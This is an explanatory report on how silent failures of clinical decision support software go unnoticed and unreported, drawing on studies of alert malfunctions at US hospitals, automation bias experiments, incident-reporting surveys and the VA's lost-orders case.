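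A survey also captures only incidents that someone noticed. One physician wrote that the software gave no alert about a blood thinner and that two lumbar punctures followed, a combination that risks bleeding around the spine. Someone evidently realised afterwards that an alert was missing. Otherwise, the case would be absent from the survey as well as from the incident reports.

Physicians were much more likely to formally report some types of incident than others. The table gives the types of incident for which Schwappach and colleagues published a reporting rate.

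| Type of incident | Incidents described | Share formally reported |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, outages and slow performance | 61 | 70.5% |
| Security and access problems | 10 | 70.0% |
| Ordering, decision support and alerts | 97 | 45.4% |
| Wrong patient selected | 65 | 36.9% |
| Confusing or poorly designed screens | 84 | 29.7% |

Physicians described 84 incidents with confusing screens and 61 with crashes or slow performance. Based on the reporting rates, about 25 of the incidents with confusing screens were formally reported, compared with about 43 of those with crashes or slow performance. A hospital that ranked its software problems by the number of formal reports would wrongly place crashes and slow performance above confusing screens.

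A likely reason is that a crash is obviously the computer's fault, whereas a doctor who misreads a cluttered screen may blame herself. This bias may not be the same everywhere. Schwappach and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 2,379 incident reports about electronic records, 73% of which concerned the interaction between people and computers. Finnish staff were evidently willing to report such problems, but the category is broad and the study cannot show how many they left unreported.

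### How the software's part gets lost

Suppose a nurse gives the wrong dose because two lines on a screen look alike. The reporting form will probably have a category for medication errors, and she will choose it. Schwappach and colleagues say that errors caused by poor software design are likely to be reported this way, since the medication is the most obvious part of the problem. A count of software incidents will then leave out her error, even though she reported it.

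Analysts can sometimes recover such cases. *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* (Jabin, 2026) describes searching reports for keywords and then reading the accounts by hand. Schwappach and colleagues cite a study of 9,000 reports about medication and electronic records in children's care, which found that usability problems had contributed to a third of the incidents. This approach works only if the reporter described what happened on the screen. Even in the Swiss survey, which asked specifically about the electronic record, 24 of the 409 incidents were described too vaguely to classify. A report might contain only the words "medication administration error", and the cause could be a misleading screen or a mislabelled syringe.

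Reporters often cannot describe the software's part in an incident because they never saw it. A Swiss physician stopped a steroid order and prescribed a new dose to start the next day, but the software changed the start date to "immediately" and the patient received a double dose. The physician could recognise the fault because they knew what they had entered. A nurse would have seen an ordinary order from a doctor, and any report from the nurse would most likely have described a prescribing error. Jabin warns that digital systems can hide how a failure happened and make it harder for frontline staff to recognise.

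Schwappach and colleagues suggest building a reporting button into the electronic record, so that a report could include a screenshot and technical details. That would give analysts better evidence when a user suspects the software, but a missing alert would still go unreported unless somebody realised that it should have appeared.

Other problems go to the IT help desk, which is sensible when a doctor needs her screen fixed and may be the quickest way to protect patients during an outage. But the help-desk ticket may describe only a technical fault, not the patient whose treatment it delayed, and the hospital's safety staff may never see it. Telling IT also doesn't guarantee a repair. Some Swiss physicians wrote that they had raised serious problems and received no response, which gives them little reason to report the next one.

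Contracts between vendors and healthcare providers can also contain "gag clauses", which Schwappach and colleagues describe as limiting clinicians' freedom to share information about safety problems, including screenshots. These clauses don't necessarily stop a doctor from filing a report inside her own hospital. They probably mainly affect other hospitals that use the same product, whose staff may have to discover the same fault themselves. The research that Schwappach and colleagues cite on gag clauses dates from 2009 to 2023, so it is weak evidence about contracts now in force, and national law may override some of these clauses. They don't estimate how many reports the clauses have suppressed.

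### Why chart review seldom finds the software cause

Reviewers who read medical records have found far more harm than staff report, but harm from software is difficult to measure this way because a medical record mostly contains the results of a clinician's work with the software. It usually shows the order that the doctor placed, but not how the screen looked at the time, which other records were open, or which alert should have appeared and did not.

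A reviewer who found the double dose of steroid would see a start date that looked like the doctor's choice. The reviewer would have no reason to suspect the software unless someone had written in the notes that it changed the date.

Wrong-patient orders are even harder to detect. If staff scan the wrong patient, that patient's record contains a scan with no clear reason for it, while the record of the patient who needed the scan shows only a delay. A reviewer would have to compare the two records to understand what happened. Reviewers using the Global Trigger Tool see only a sample of patients' records, so they would rarely have both.

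Software logs contain some of the missing detail, and researchers can use them to trace an order that a clinician cancelled after three minutes. The trigger tool procedure does not include these logs. Reviewers could add them, but Adelman already considers intensive chart review unfeasible across large health systems. Reconstructing what the software did in each case would take even longer and require technical knowledge that few nurses or physicians have.

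### Can the general capture rates stand in?

None of these studies measures what share of harm from health IT is reported. To calculate that share, researchers would have to find harmed patients without relying on reports, decide in each case whether software had contributed, and then look for a matching incident report. The retract-and-reorder studies count errors that did no harm. The Swiss survey covers only incidents that physicians noticed and remembered. Ordinary record reviews find harm but seldom establish whether software contributed to it.

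The nearest substitute is the capture rate for hospital harm in general, which is about 4% or 5% on an ordinary ward. The rate is probably lower for software faults that look like human mistakes, because software problems can be missed in more ways. It may not be lower for crashes and outages, which physicians reported more readily than other problems in the Swiss data.

The answer also depends on what counts as captured. If any report about the harmed patient counts, an incident filed under medication is still captured. If the report must identify the software as a possible cause, the capture rate will be the same or lower. This stricter rate is more relevant to a hospital trying to repair its software. When the whole record system crashes for an hour, everyone on the ward knows the cause, and a report will probably identify it. The altered start date might also lead to a report, but that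 report may well attribute the double dose to the doctor's prescribing.

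## Why is a problem that software failed to flag so hard to notice?

People usually catch their own errors by comparing what happened with what they intended. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) identifies three things this requires: feedback about an action or its result, an expected result to compare it with, and someone watching for a difference. A clinician who relies on software to flag problems may have none of these when it misses one.

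Psychologists divide errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, a person intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, for instance by clicking the neighbouring name in a list. In a lapse, the person forgets to do something, and in a mistake the intention itself is wrong. The psychologist James Reason expected people to catch slips and lapses quickly but to need outside help with mistakes. Alexander thinks this is too optimistic about lapses, because someone who forgets to do something has no reason to watch for its effects.

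The older studies she reviews mostly support her. Allwood asked 16 people to think aloud while solving statistics problems. They caught 87% of their slips and 52% of their errors of method, but seemed to find skipped steps hard to detect. Sellen asked 75 people to report the errors they made during the day. Lapses made up 26% of these, and people noticed them when something jogged their memory. The true share was probably higher, since nobody could report a lapse they never remembered.

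The doctor who misses an overdue thyroid test has a harder time noticing her error than someone who forgets a task they meant to do. She never meant to order the test, so she has no forgotten intention to recall. She wrongly believes that no test is due, and everything she does at the visit fits that belief.

The case for thinking such errors unusually hard to notice rests on five claims, and some have much better support than others.

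### Silence is ambiguous

When no thyroid reminder appears, the software may have checked the record and found the test up to date. It may also have no rule for the patient's drug, or the rule may be broken. The doctor sees the same screen in all three cases.

A clinician who sees no reminder is usually right to assume that no test is overdue. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients on a drug are overdue for a test, and that the software shows a reminder for 95 of them and for nobody else. Of the 905 patients without a reminder, only 5 are overdue, or about 0.6%. If the reminder then stops working completely, all 1,000 patients are without one and 10% of them are overdue. The risk that a patient without a reminder is overdue has risen about eighteenfold, but each blank screen looks the same as before.

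The doctor may not notice that reminders have become rarer. If she sees 12 of these patients a year, she should expect only about one reminder even when the rule works, and she has a 30% chance of seeing none. A year without reminders is so weak as evidence of a fault that it helps explain how software can fail unnoticed for years. This applies less to frequent alerts, because a doctor who normally saw the reminder several times a day would probably notice its absence within a week.

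### People learn slowly from missing cues

Animals and people learn more easily from something that is present than from something that is absent. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, and the original experiments used pigeons. In *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, a McMaster University thesis, Sainsbury (1969) describes birds that had to tell apart two displays that differed only in one distinctive feature. The pigeons learned to do this when the feature was on the display that led to a reward. They did not learn when it was on the other display, so that its absence signalled the reward, even though the feature was equally informative in both cases.

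Bottjer and Hearst found the same asymmetry when the distinguishing feature was an extra delivery of food before a trial, and they also found it within individual pigeons. Reberg and Leclerc (1977), in *A feature positive effect in conditioned suppression*, found it in rats learning which signals meant an electric shock. Tufts University's *Concepts* describes a classroom exercise in which students choose between pairs of numbers and get immediate feedback. Most learn the rule within ten trials if it depends on a feature that is present, but almost none learn it within twenty if it depends on an absent one. The exercise is a teaching demonstration, so it is weaker evidence than the animal experiments.

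One explanation is that learning depends on surprise. *Mechanisms of object recognition*, a review of research on pigeons, notes that an animal can learn that a cue means "no food" only after it has come to expect food, which takes time. Likewise, a missing reminder can surprise only a doctor who was expecting one.

Noticing an absence was in some ways easier in the laboratory than it is in a clinic. The students learned at once whether they were right, and the absence of the feature always meant the same thing. A doctor may never find out that a reminder was missing, and most blank screens are harmless. However, the experiments tested how people learn a rule over many trials, and a doctor who knows the monitoring schedule can work out that a test is due without learning it from the screen. The feature-positive effect makes it more plausible that missing reminders are hard to notice, but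 the argument does not depend on it.

### The person who could notice has stopped looking

The strongest evidence comes from flight simulations. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that prompted them whenever a gauge or the map called for a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events.

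Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Both groups had the same gauges, which suggests that the difference came from reliance on the aid.

A student who did not look at the gauge missed the event and so had no reason to doubt the aid. Looking would have revealed both the event and the aid's failure to announce it. Not looking therefore caused both the error and the failure to notice it. People mostly see the failures they catch in time, which makes the software look safer than it is.

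Students who said they had handed responsibility to the aid made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44). Those who thought the aid often missed events tended to make fewer (−0.32), although this could be because students who kept checking the gauges noticed more of the aid's failures. On average, students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. This general distrust did not protect them from missing many of the events it failed to announce.

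A second person may not help if they rely on the same software. A pharmacist who checks a prescription with the same faulty software as the doctor can miss the same problem. Skitka also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all using an aid that missed six events. Participants made 1.85 omission errors on average, and having a partner made no significant difference. The partner also had multiplication problems to solve, so an undistracted partner might have done better, though clinicians are often distracted too.

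Some users keep checking the software. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a simulator study in which professional pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect. In a hospital where hundreds of doctors use the same reminder, a few will probably still keep their own lists of test dates, and one of them may discover the fault. This fits Wright and colleagues' finding that users often knew about malfunctions. The shared cause explains why the doctor who makes the error seldom notices it, but it doesn't explain why everyone else in the hospital would miss it too.

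### The harm comes late and looks like illness

People can also discover an error from its results. In Sellen's study, people detected about 40% of their errors from an unexpected outcome. To do this, they had to see the outcome, know what they had expected and connect the two. The doctor who renewed the amiodarone prescription saw none of the consequences, and the doctor who treated the patient's thyroid had no expectation about the reminder.

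Hospital staff can easily misread the consequences of medication errors, as a 1962 study by Barker, summarised by Alexander, shows. Barker compared what an observer saw nine nurses do with what the nurses reported. The observer recorded 93 medication errors, 37% of them missed doses, and the nurses noticed none. When patients developed complications from inadequate medication, staff attributed them to the illness, a poor response to treatment, a placebo effect or a drug reaction. Barker estimated that about 51,000 errors occurred in a year in which staff filed 36 reports.

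That ratio comes from nine nurses using paper cards, so it is weak evidence about a modern hospital. But the misreading is still common, judging by the reasons hospitals gave HHS OIG for the events they missed.

Some problems that software fails to flag are easier to notice than others. If it fails to warn about an allergy, the patient may react within minutes, and staff will first check the record for an allergy. If they find one, someone is likely to ask why there was no warning. Missed monitoring and drug damage that develops over weeks or months are probably harder to notice.

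### Somebody has to imagine the missing alert

Even a doctor who notices an overdue test will probably blame a colleague for forgetting it, because to suspect the software, the doctor would have to realize that an alert should have appeared.

Memory may make this harder. When the pilots in a study by Mosier and colleagues described how they had made their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If doctors do the same, one who is asked whether a reminder appeared may confidently and mistakenly say yes. This is only a possibility, since the study was about pilots and cockpit displays, but it is a reason for investigators not to rely on interviews alone.

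Some clinicians do notice a missing alert, as the Swiss physician did with the blood thinner. This is probably easier when the danger is well known and the alert is familiar than when the alert is for a yearly blood test.

### Bad advice usually leaves more evidence

Following wrong advice usually leaves evidence. If a false alert persuades a doctor to halve a dose, the patient's record will contain the new dose, and the software may have logged the alert. Another clinician can see the change and ask about it. If the doctor overrides the alert instead, the log may contain her reason.

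Wrong advice is also easier to question than missing advice. Skitka taught some participants about both omission and commission errors. They made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 among those with ordinary training, but their omission errors did not fall. A likely reason is that an instruction from the aid prompted them to apply what they had been taught, while a problem the aid missed came with no such prompt.

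Harm from a false alert is sometimes harder to notice than harm from a missing one. A false alert can lead a doctor to withhold a safe drug, as some participants did in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues. In a real hospital, the patient's record would contain no order for the drug, and a reviewer might see only an untreated condition. The best evidence would be the alert log, if the hospital kept one and someone checked it. But when a missing alert lets a dangerous prescription through, the order is in the record, where a pharmacist can find it.

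Whether an error is one of omission or commission therefore only partly predicts whether anyone will notice it. Detection also depends on whether staff can compare what happened with what should have happened.

### Why staff report so many missed doses

Missed doses of medicine are among the most frequently reported medication incidents, so omissions are not always hard to see. Roughead and Semple (2009), in *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, found that omission was the most common type of incident in reports from South Australia (28%) and Western Australia (36% to 37%). Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman (2020), in *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals*, examined 775 Swedish reports and found that missed doses were the second most common type, after wrong doses. In *Voluntary Neonatal Medication Incident Reporting*, which covers newborn care, late, early and missing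 doses together made up 32% of the reported errors in giving drugs.

Nurses also admit to such errors when researchers ask. In *Associations of Insomnia, Fatigue, and Overtime Work With Self‐Reported Medication Errors*, a survey of nurses who care for patients around the time of an anaesthetic, 140 reported at least one kind of medication error in the previous three months. The most common was a missed dose, which just over half of them reported.

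A missed dose is easier to notice than a problem that software failed to flag, because a schedule shows when the patient should have had it. *Medication omission rates in New Zealand residential aged care homes* (Garratt, Kerse and colleagues, 2020) defines an omission as a prescribed medicine that the resident has not taken by the time the next dose is due. With that definition, the researchers could count omissions from electronic records without asking staff to recall or report them. Similarly, in *Prevalence, nature and predictors of omitted medication doses in mental health hospitals*, pharmacy teams checked 18,664 scheduled doses on 27 wards and found that patients had not received 2,717 (14.6%).

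Nurses give most doses and also file most reports, which probably inflates the share of missed doses in incident reports. In a South Australian survey that Roughead and Semple cite, every nurse claimed to always report a drug error that required corrective treatment, compared with 40% of doctors. But this difference in reporting cannot explain the thousands of omissions that pharmacy teams found without relying on reports.

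Omissions can also make up a large share of reports even when staff report few of them. The Western Australian figures for 2005–06 work out at about 1,900 reports of omitted medicines across the state in a year. The pharmacy teams found more omitted doses than that on 27 wards in six days. The comparison is rough, because the hospitals differed in type and country, and Garratt and colleagues note that staff sometimes withhold a dose for good clinical reasons. Even so, staff probably leave most missed doses unreported.

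The schedule is useful only for drugs on it. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory explains that a drug can be left out at any stage. Staff may leave it off the list they make when a patient is admitted, a doctor may forget to order it, or a pharmacist may not enter the order. If a nurse then gives every dose on the schedule, the schedule looks complete even though the patient has gone without the drug. To find the error, somebody has to compare the schedule with an earlier source, such as the patient's own list of medicines.

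Somebody also has to compare what was done with what was ordered. The nurses in Barker's study worked from medication cards, and nobody checked these against the doctors' original orders. That may be why none of the nurses noticed the missed doses, which made up 37% of the errors.

### What pilots report

Aviation is another apparent counterexample. Pilots and others voluntarily send reports to the American Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Alexander analysed 245 of these reports from airline crews and classed 107 of the errors, or 44%, as omissions. In a typical case, a captain became distracted while climbing and did not level off at the altitude air traffic control had assigned.

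For most of the reports, she could also tell who had noticed the error.

| Who noticed the error | Omissions | Commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | 47 (52%) | 73 (57%) |
| The person who made it | 22 (24%) | 23 (18%) |
| The other crew member | 16 (18%) | 29 (23%) |
| Other ground staff | 5 (6%) | 3 (2%) |

Pilots caught a slightly larger share of their own omissions than of their other errors, though the difference was not statistically significant. Alexander had expected them to be poor at catching omissions. Of the caught omissions that were reported in enough detail, crews found half through a routine check, such as going through the aircraft's settings at a set point in the flight. Like a medication schedule, a routine check prompts people to look for something that is missing.

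Air traffic controllers noticed more omissions than anyone else. A controller knows what altitude the pilot should be at and can see the aircraft's actual altitude without relying on the pilot's instruments or attention. The partners in Skitka's experiment used the same aid as the person they were supposed to help, which may be why they made so little difference. An independent observer seems to help most when they have their own record of what should happen.

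The reports also exclude errors that nobody noticed, and pilots have an unusual reason to file reports. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the authorities usually waive the penalty. Alexander attributes the large share of errors caught by controllers to this rule, because pilots gain most from reporting a deviation when a controller has seen it. *The Effect of Interruptions on Flight Crew Performance* also warns that incidents for which nobody needs immunity are less likely to be in the database. The 44% therefore shows that pilots report many omissions that someone noticed, but it doesn't show that most omissions are noticed.

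Most of the omissions in Alexander's sample were also not automation omission errors in the sense that matters for clinical software. A captain who forgets to level off has a lapse whether or not he was relying on an alarm. She expected more omissions on highly automated aircraft, where the system can act without the pilot's input and the pilot may fail to intervene. Omissions made up 42% of errors on those aircraft and 47% on conventional ones, a difference that was not significant. The comparison is weak evidence because her counts for the two types of aircraft are inconsistent across the thesis.

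Even studies that looked specifically for trouble with automation did not separately count cases where it failed to give a warning. *Flight Deck Automation* (1994) sorted problems in ASRS reports into automation failure, programming errors, distraction while programming, and mismanagement or confusion. Events that a crew missed because the automation gave no warning might fall under automation failure, but they have no separate category. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate...* examined 200 reports of poor monitoring. In 46 of them, crews had failed to monitor automation or guidance settings that a pilot had selected, and in 35 they had failed to monitor aircraft systems such as fuel or hydraulics. According to the paper, the sample is not representative, and neither figure shows how often crews were relying on an alarm that did not sound.

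### When omissions go unseen

Some omissions, such as missed doses and missed altitudes, are noticed because somebody compares what happened with a record of what should have happened. Omissions are most likely to go unnoticed when no such record exists or nobody makes the comparison.

Clinical software is often meant to make the comparison. The amiodarone patient's record contained the date she started the drug and her past thyroid test results. Any doctor who looked up both could have worked out that a test was due, but the hospital used a reminder for this, and nobody was checking after it stopped working.

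## How long have silent failures of clinical software gone undetected?

The thyroid reminder at the Boston hospital was broken for more than three years before the team that looked after it found out by accident. At the same hospital, a reminder about lead tests for young children failed for more than two years. When other faults made the software show too many alerts, users complained almost at once.

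### Four malfunctions at one hospital

Wright and colleagues investigated all four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital. The thyroid reminder broke in November 2009, when the code for amiodarone in the hospital's outpatient record changed from 40 to 7099 and nobody updated the rule to match. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their doctors still got reminders. Patients who started it later had the new code, but none of them was due a reminder until they had taken it for a year, so the fault had no noticeable effect during the first year. After that, reminders slowly became rarer as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients started it.

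In February 2013 Adam Wright, who led the study, was demonstrating the software with the thyroid reminder as his example. The reminder failed to appear for several test patients who had been on amiodarone for over a year without a thyroid test. Staff fixed it the next day.

His team then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared over several years. One graph immediately looked wrong. An alert prompting doctors to order a lead test for two-year-olds had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. Someone had added two conditions to the alert's rule, apparently by mistake, one about gender and one about smoking. Neither specified a value to match, and the software treated both as false for every child, so the alert stopped appearing.

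Somebody later removed the two conditions, and the alert resumed. They left no note in the change log, so it is unclear whether they had spotted the problem or were just tidying up. Wright's team discovered the fault more than a year after it had ended.

The other two malfunctions produced false alerts. In one, a software upgrade caused reminders to appear for the wrong patients, including one suggesting a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. In the other, after a server restarted, an outside service that classified drugs stopped recognising aspirin and similar drugs as antiplatelet drugs, which help prevent clots. Doctors then got reminders to prescribe an antiplatelet drug for heart patients who were already taking one.

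| Malfunction | How long it lasted | Estimated effect on alerts | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid reminder | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missing | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test reminder | 850 days | 176,708 missing | Researchers' graphs, after it had ended |
| Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 too many | Many users reported it immediately |
| Drug classification fault | 19 days | 69,592 too many | Users began reporting it almost immediately |

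Users complained about the antiplatelet reminders almost at once, but the hospital's teams took weeks to find the cause.

### What a missing alert counts

Nobody can count alerts that never appeared, so Wright and colleagues estimated them in four steps.

1. They took the number of times the alert fired each day before and after the malfunction.

2. They fitted a linear model to these counts, allowing for gradual growth over time and for quieter weekends.

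3. They used the model to predict how often the alert would have fired each day during the malfunction if it had been working.

4. They subtracted the number of times it actually fired.

For the thyroid reminder, the model predicted 33,293 firings and the software recorded 23,519, leaving 9,774 missing. The reminder was still firing about 71% as often as expected, which must have made the fault harder to notice. The estimate depends on the reminder having fired at a normal rate before the fault and after the repair. But once repaired, the reminder began firing for all the overdue patients it had skipped, which may have raised the later rate above normal and made the estimate somewhat too high.

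The same alert can also fire many times for one patient, because the software generates it again whenever someone changes the chart or a new user opens it. If each overdue amiodarone patient would have triggered the reminder ten times, the 9,774 missing firings would represent fewer than a thousand patients. The true number of repeats is unknown, and Wright and colleagues say only that there were probably fewer patients than firings.

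A missed alert does not always harm the patient. Some doctors would have ordered the test anyway, and others would have ignored the reminder. The lead alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working throughout, so a doctor who missed a child's test at two might still have got a prompt at three. These figures measure how long the software failed and roughly how often, but not how many children had undetected lead poisoning or how many patients had untreated thyroid disease.

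### Silence or size?

The two silent faults lasted far longer than the two noisy ones, but the noisy ones were also much larger. The antiplatelet fault produced roughly 3,700 extra alerts a day, while the lead fault suppressed about 208 reminders a day and the thyroid fault about 8. Users may have reported the noisy faults quickly partly because of their size, not only because people notice an unwanted alert more readily than a missing one.

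The two explanations are partly connected. An alert that fails can lose at most its normal number of firings, but a fault can cause any number of extra alerts. Silent failures will therefore tend to change the number of alerts less, even when they affect just as many patients.

A case from another hospital suggests that whether users report a fault depends on more than its size. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital that used an outside service to check whether doctors' orders for scans were appropriate. For four days, a faulty connection stopped the results from reaching the electronic record. The alert had been firing more than 1,000 times a day and stopped completely. No user complained, and automated monitoring caught the fault. Doctors might have complained eventually, and some were probably glad to see fewer alerts, but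 even a loss of this size did not prompt the rapid reports that followed the noisy faults in Boston.

### A search through five years of alerts

Brigham and Women's had built its own record system, so its faults might have been specific to that software. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for similar faults at a 576-bed hospital in Portland, Oregon, that used Epic, a widely sold system. They examined 226 alert rules over five years. Some rules were newer than others, so they added up the months each had been active, for a total of 8,300 "alert-months".

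One of the researchers looked through graphs of every rule and picked out 21 with suspicious patterns. The team then searched the hospital's records and questioned the staff who maintained the software. They confirmed four malfunctions, found innocent explanations for eight patterns, and could not explain the other nine. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had previously identified any of the four malfunctions.

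Three of the malfunctions silenced an alert, completely or almost completely.

- An alert made sure that doctors ordering enoxaparin, a blood thinner, used a form recording who was managing the treatment. It had fired between about 60 and 100 times a month for years, then dropped below ten. Routine maintenance of the drug list had given doctors a version of enoxaparin that the alert did not recognise.

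- An alert warned staff when a patient was about to go home without a flu vaccine that a doctor had ordered. Someone had to switch it on every autumn, and in two separate years the analyst who normally did so was on leave. The first missed season was 2011–12, so that lapse went unnoticed for at least three years.

- An alert in a blood cancer clinic flagged patients with no recent height measurement, which staff need in order to calculate doses of many chemotherapy drugs. It stopped in March 2014 because the hospital had discontinued the clinic's entry in its scheduling and billing system.

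The fourth malfunction made an alert fire more often instead of less. In October 2010, an analyst added to the list of drugs that would suppress an alert recommending antiplatelet drugs for heart patients. This should have made the alert rarer, but it began firing at least twice as often. Nobody could explain the increase or why the rate later fell again. This malfunction also went unnoticed until the study.

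This case is an exception to the idea that users report faults that produce extra alerts. The alert had been firing about 200 times a month, so doubling it added only six or seven alerts a day across the hospital, about as many as went missing each day in the Boston thyroid case. Small increases or decreases in alerts may escape notice, especially where doctors already see many they consider pointless.

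Kassakian and colleagues estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will probably find one or two malfunctions a year. Their four confirmed cases amount to a little over one a year per 200 alerts. They think several of the nine unexplained patterns were probably malfunctions too. If all nine were, the rate would be nearly four a year per 200 alerts.

### Why the cause is hard to reconstruct

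The nine patterns remain unexplained partly because they were discovered late. When an analyst in Portland edited a rule, the software overwrote the old version, so there was often no earlier version to compare with the current one. Kassakian and colleagues were sometimes trying to explain an event from five years earlier, and they suspect the patterns would have been much easier to explain at the time.

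Wright's team also had trouble tracing edits to the lead reminder. Analysts were supposed to record every edit in a database, but it contained no change to the reminder since 2006. The software also logged edits automatically, but a fault in the log made it impossible to work out their order or dates. The team finally had backup tapes restored from one month before and one month after the reminder failed, and compared the two versions of its rule.

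If someone had filed an incident report in 2010 about a child with no lead test, it would have been valuable even if it said little about the software, because someone could have checked the rule while it was still broken. By the time the team investigated, the rule was working again, so testing it would have found nothing wrong.

### What control charts can find

Inspecting hundreds of graphs by eye takes a lot of skilled time, so Kassakian and colleagues also tried control charts, a standard method in manufacturing. A control chart plots how often something happens each week or month and flags counts that differ too much from the average to be likely by chance. Their charts flagged a rule if it met any of four conditions:

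- a single count more than three standard deviations from the average;
- two out of three consecutive counts more than two standard deviations away, on the same side;
- eight or more consecutive counts on the same side of the average;
- six or more counts steadily rising or falling.

For simple counts, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average. An alert that normally fires 100 times a month has a standard deviation of about 10, so the chart would flag any month with fewer than 70 firings. If the alert broke completely, the chart would flag it in the first full month.

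A rare alert is harder to monitor. If it normally fires four times a month, the standard deviation is two, and a month with no firings is only two standard deviations below average. The first two conditions would never detect a complete failure, and the third would take eight months, or eight weeks if the hospital used weekly counts.

The thyroid reminder should have fired about 850 times a month, often enough for a chart to have shown its decline, probably well before 2013. But no chart could have shown the fault in its first year, because the number of reminders had not yet changed.

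The researchers could use control charts for 154 of the 226 rules (68%), because the others had no period stable enough to serve as a baseline. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious patterns among those rules, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 rules that had looked normal in the visual review, so only 18 of 62 flags agreed with that review, a positive predictive value of 29%.

Both figures measure agreement with a person looking at graphs, not success at finding broken alerts. The "correct" answers included patterns with innocent explanations, and the 62 flagged rules included only three or four of the confirmed malfunctions. But the team did not investigate the 44 extra flags, some of which might have been faults the reviewer missed. The study gives good reason to think control charts can replace much of the visual inspection, but much less information about how many malfunctions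 both methods miss.

A control chart will almost certainly miss an alert that has never worked properly, because the alert's faulty rate becomes the baseline and there is no change to detect. Of the 68 malfunctioning alerts that Wright, Ai and colleagues collected, 37 had been faulty since the day they went live.

### What 68 malfunctions can and cannot show

The collection came from 14 healthcare organisations across the United States. It is useful for studying how hospitals discover malfunctions, but it can't reliably show how common each kind is. The researchers classified each malfunction by how someone discovered it and how it affected the alert.

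| How the malfunction came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| A user reported it | 37 |
| Someone reviewed how often alerts had fired | 17 |
| Someone reviewed users' reasons for overriding alerts | 5 |
| Testing | 5 |
| Other | 4 |

| What happened to the alert | Cases |
|---|---|
| It fired when it should not have | 33 |
| It did not fire when it should have | 18 |
| It fired correctly but gave the wrong text or suggested the wrong action | 14 |
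| It fired correctly but slowed the software down | 3 |

These two counts are separate, so they do not show how many of the 18 silent failures users reported, which could be anywhere from none to all. Wright and colleagues write that users were much more likely to notice and report false alerts than missing ones, but they cite the earlier Boston study for this and give no figures of their own.

The collection also cannot show that noisy faults are nearly twice as common as silent ones, because most of its cases came from interviews with 92 people at five organisations, who could describe only malfunctions they knew about. A silent failure that nobody had discovered could enter the collection only through the researchers' own searches. They examined how often alerts had fired at four organisations and the reasons users gave for overriding alerts at one. The override reasons could hardly have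 revealed a silent failure, since users cannot override an alert that does not appear.

The interviewers may, however, have helped people remember silent failures that they would not otherwise have mentioned. When people struggled to think of examples, the interviewers described cases from the Boston study, two of which involved missing alerts. This seems unlikely to have made up for all the failures that nobody at those hospitals knew about.

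The three studies also overlap. The collection's examples include the lead reminder from Boston and a flu vaccine alert, almost certainly the one from Portland, that lapsed in two years because a staff member was on leave. Adding up the silent failures across the studies would count some of them twice.

Hospitals seem to depend heavily on users to find software faults, which is probably the method least suited to catching silent failures. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software, and 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. Users had reported malfunctions at 24 of the 29 sites. Staff had found malfunctions through ongoing testing at only 9 sites, and by reviewing the software's performance at 6. Eighteen of the officers had little or no confidence that their hospital could catch every malfunction before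 it reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey doesn't measure how common malfunctions are nationally.

### The orders that went nowhere

None of these studies traced a silent failure to the patients it harmed. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, did this for a different kind of failure, in which the software lost doctors' orders. Its inspector general reports the results in *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022).

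In October 2020, a VA hospital in Spokane, Washington, began using a new electronic record system from Cerner. Doctors ordering a scan or a follow-up appointment had to choose a location from a list, but some of the locations did not match the service. If a doctor chose one of these, the software showed the order as successfully placed but sent it to an "unknown queue" that the hospital's staff did not know existed. A VA official compared this to a post office stuffing undeliverable letters behind a bush instead of returning them to the sender.

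The false confirmation made this worse than an ordinary silent failure. A doctor who sees no thyroid reminder might still wonder whether a test is due, but one who has been told that an order went through has little reason to check. VA's previous record system would have refused the order and alerted the doctor.

Staff nevertheless discovered the problem in four days. Patients asked why nobody had scheduled their scans, and a radiology technician reported the missing orders to the software company's help desk. The next day, the company's staff found more than 2,000 lost orders. These patients could notice the failure because they knew a doctor had promised them a scan, but a patient who has never heard of yearly thyroid tests wouldn't expect one.

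The failure continued after it was discovered. From October 2020 to June 2021, the software sent more than 11,000 orders to the queue. Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022, but the inspector general still found 522 orders in the queue in June 2022, twenty months after the first help-desk report. Other hospitals had discussed problems with the queue on Cerner's user forum since 2014, long before VA began using it, but the inspector general found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about it beforehand.

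VA reviewers carried out 1,286 assessments of what had happened to patients, and identified 149 adverse events.

| VA's grade of harm | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | A homeless man at risk of suicide never got his psychiatric follow-up. He later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand, and went into hospital. |
| Moderate | 52 | A patient with swollen legs never received compression stockings and needed urgent care. |
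| Minor | 95 | A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment with a pharmacist. |

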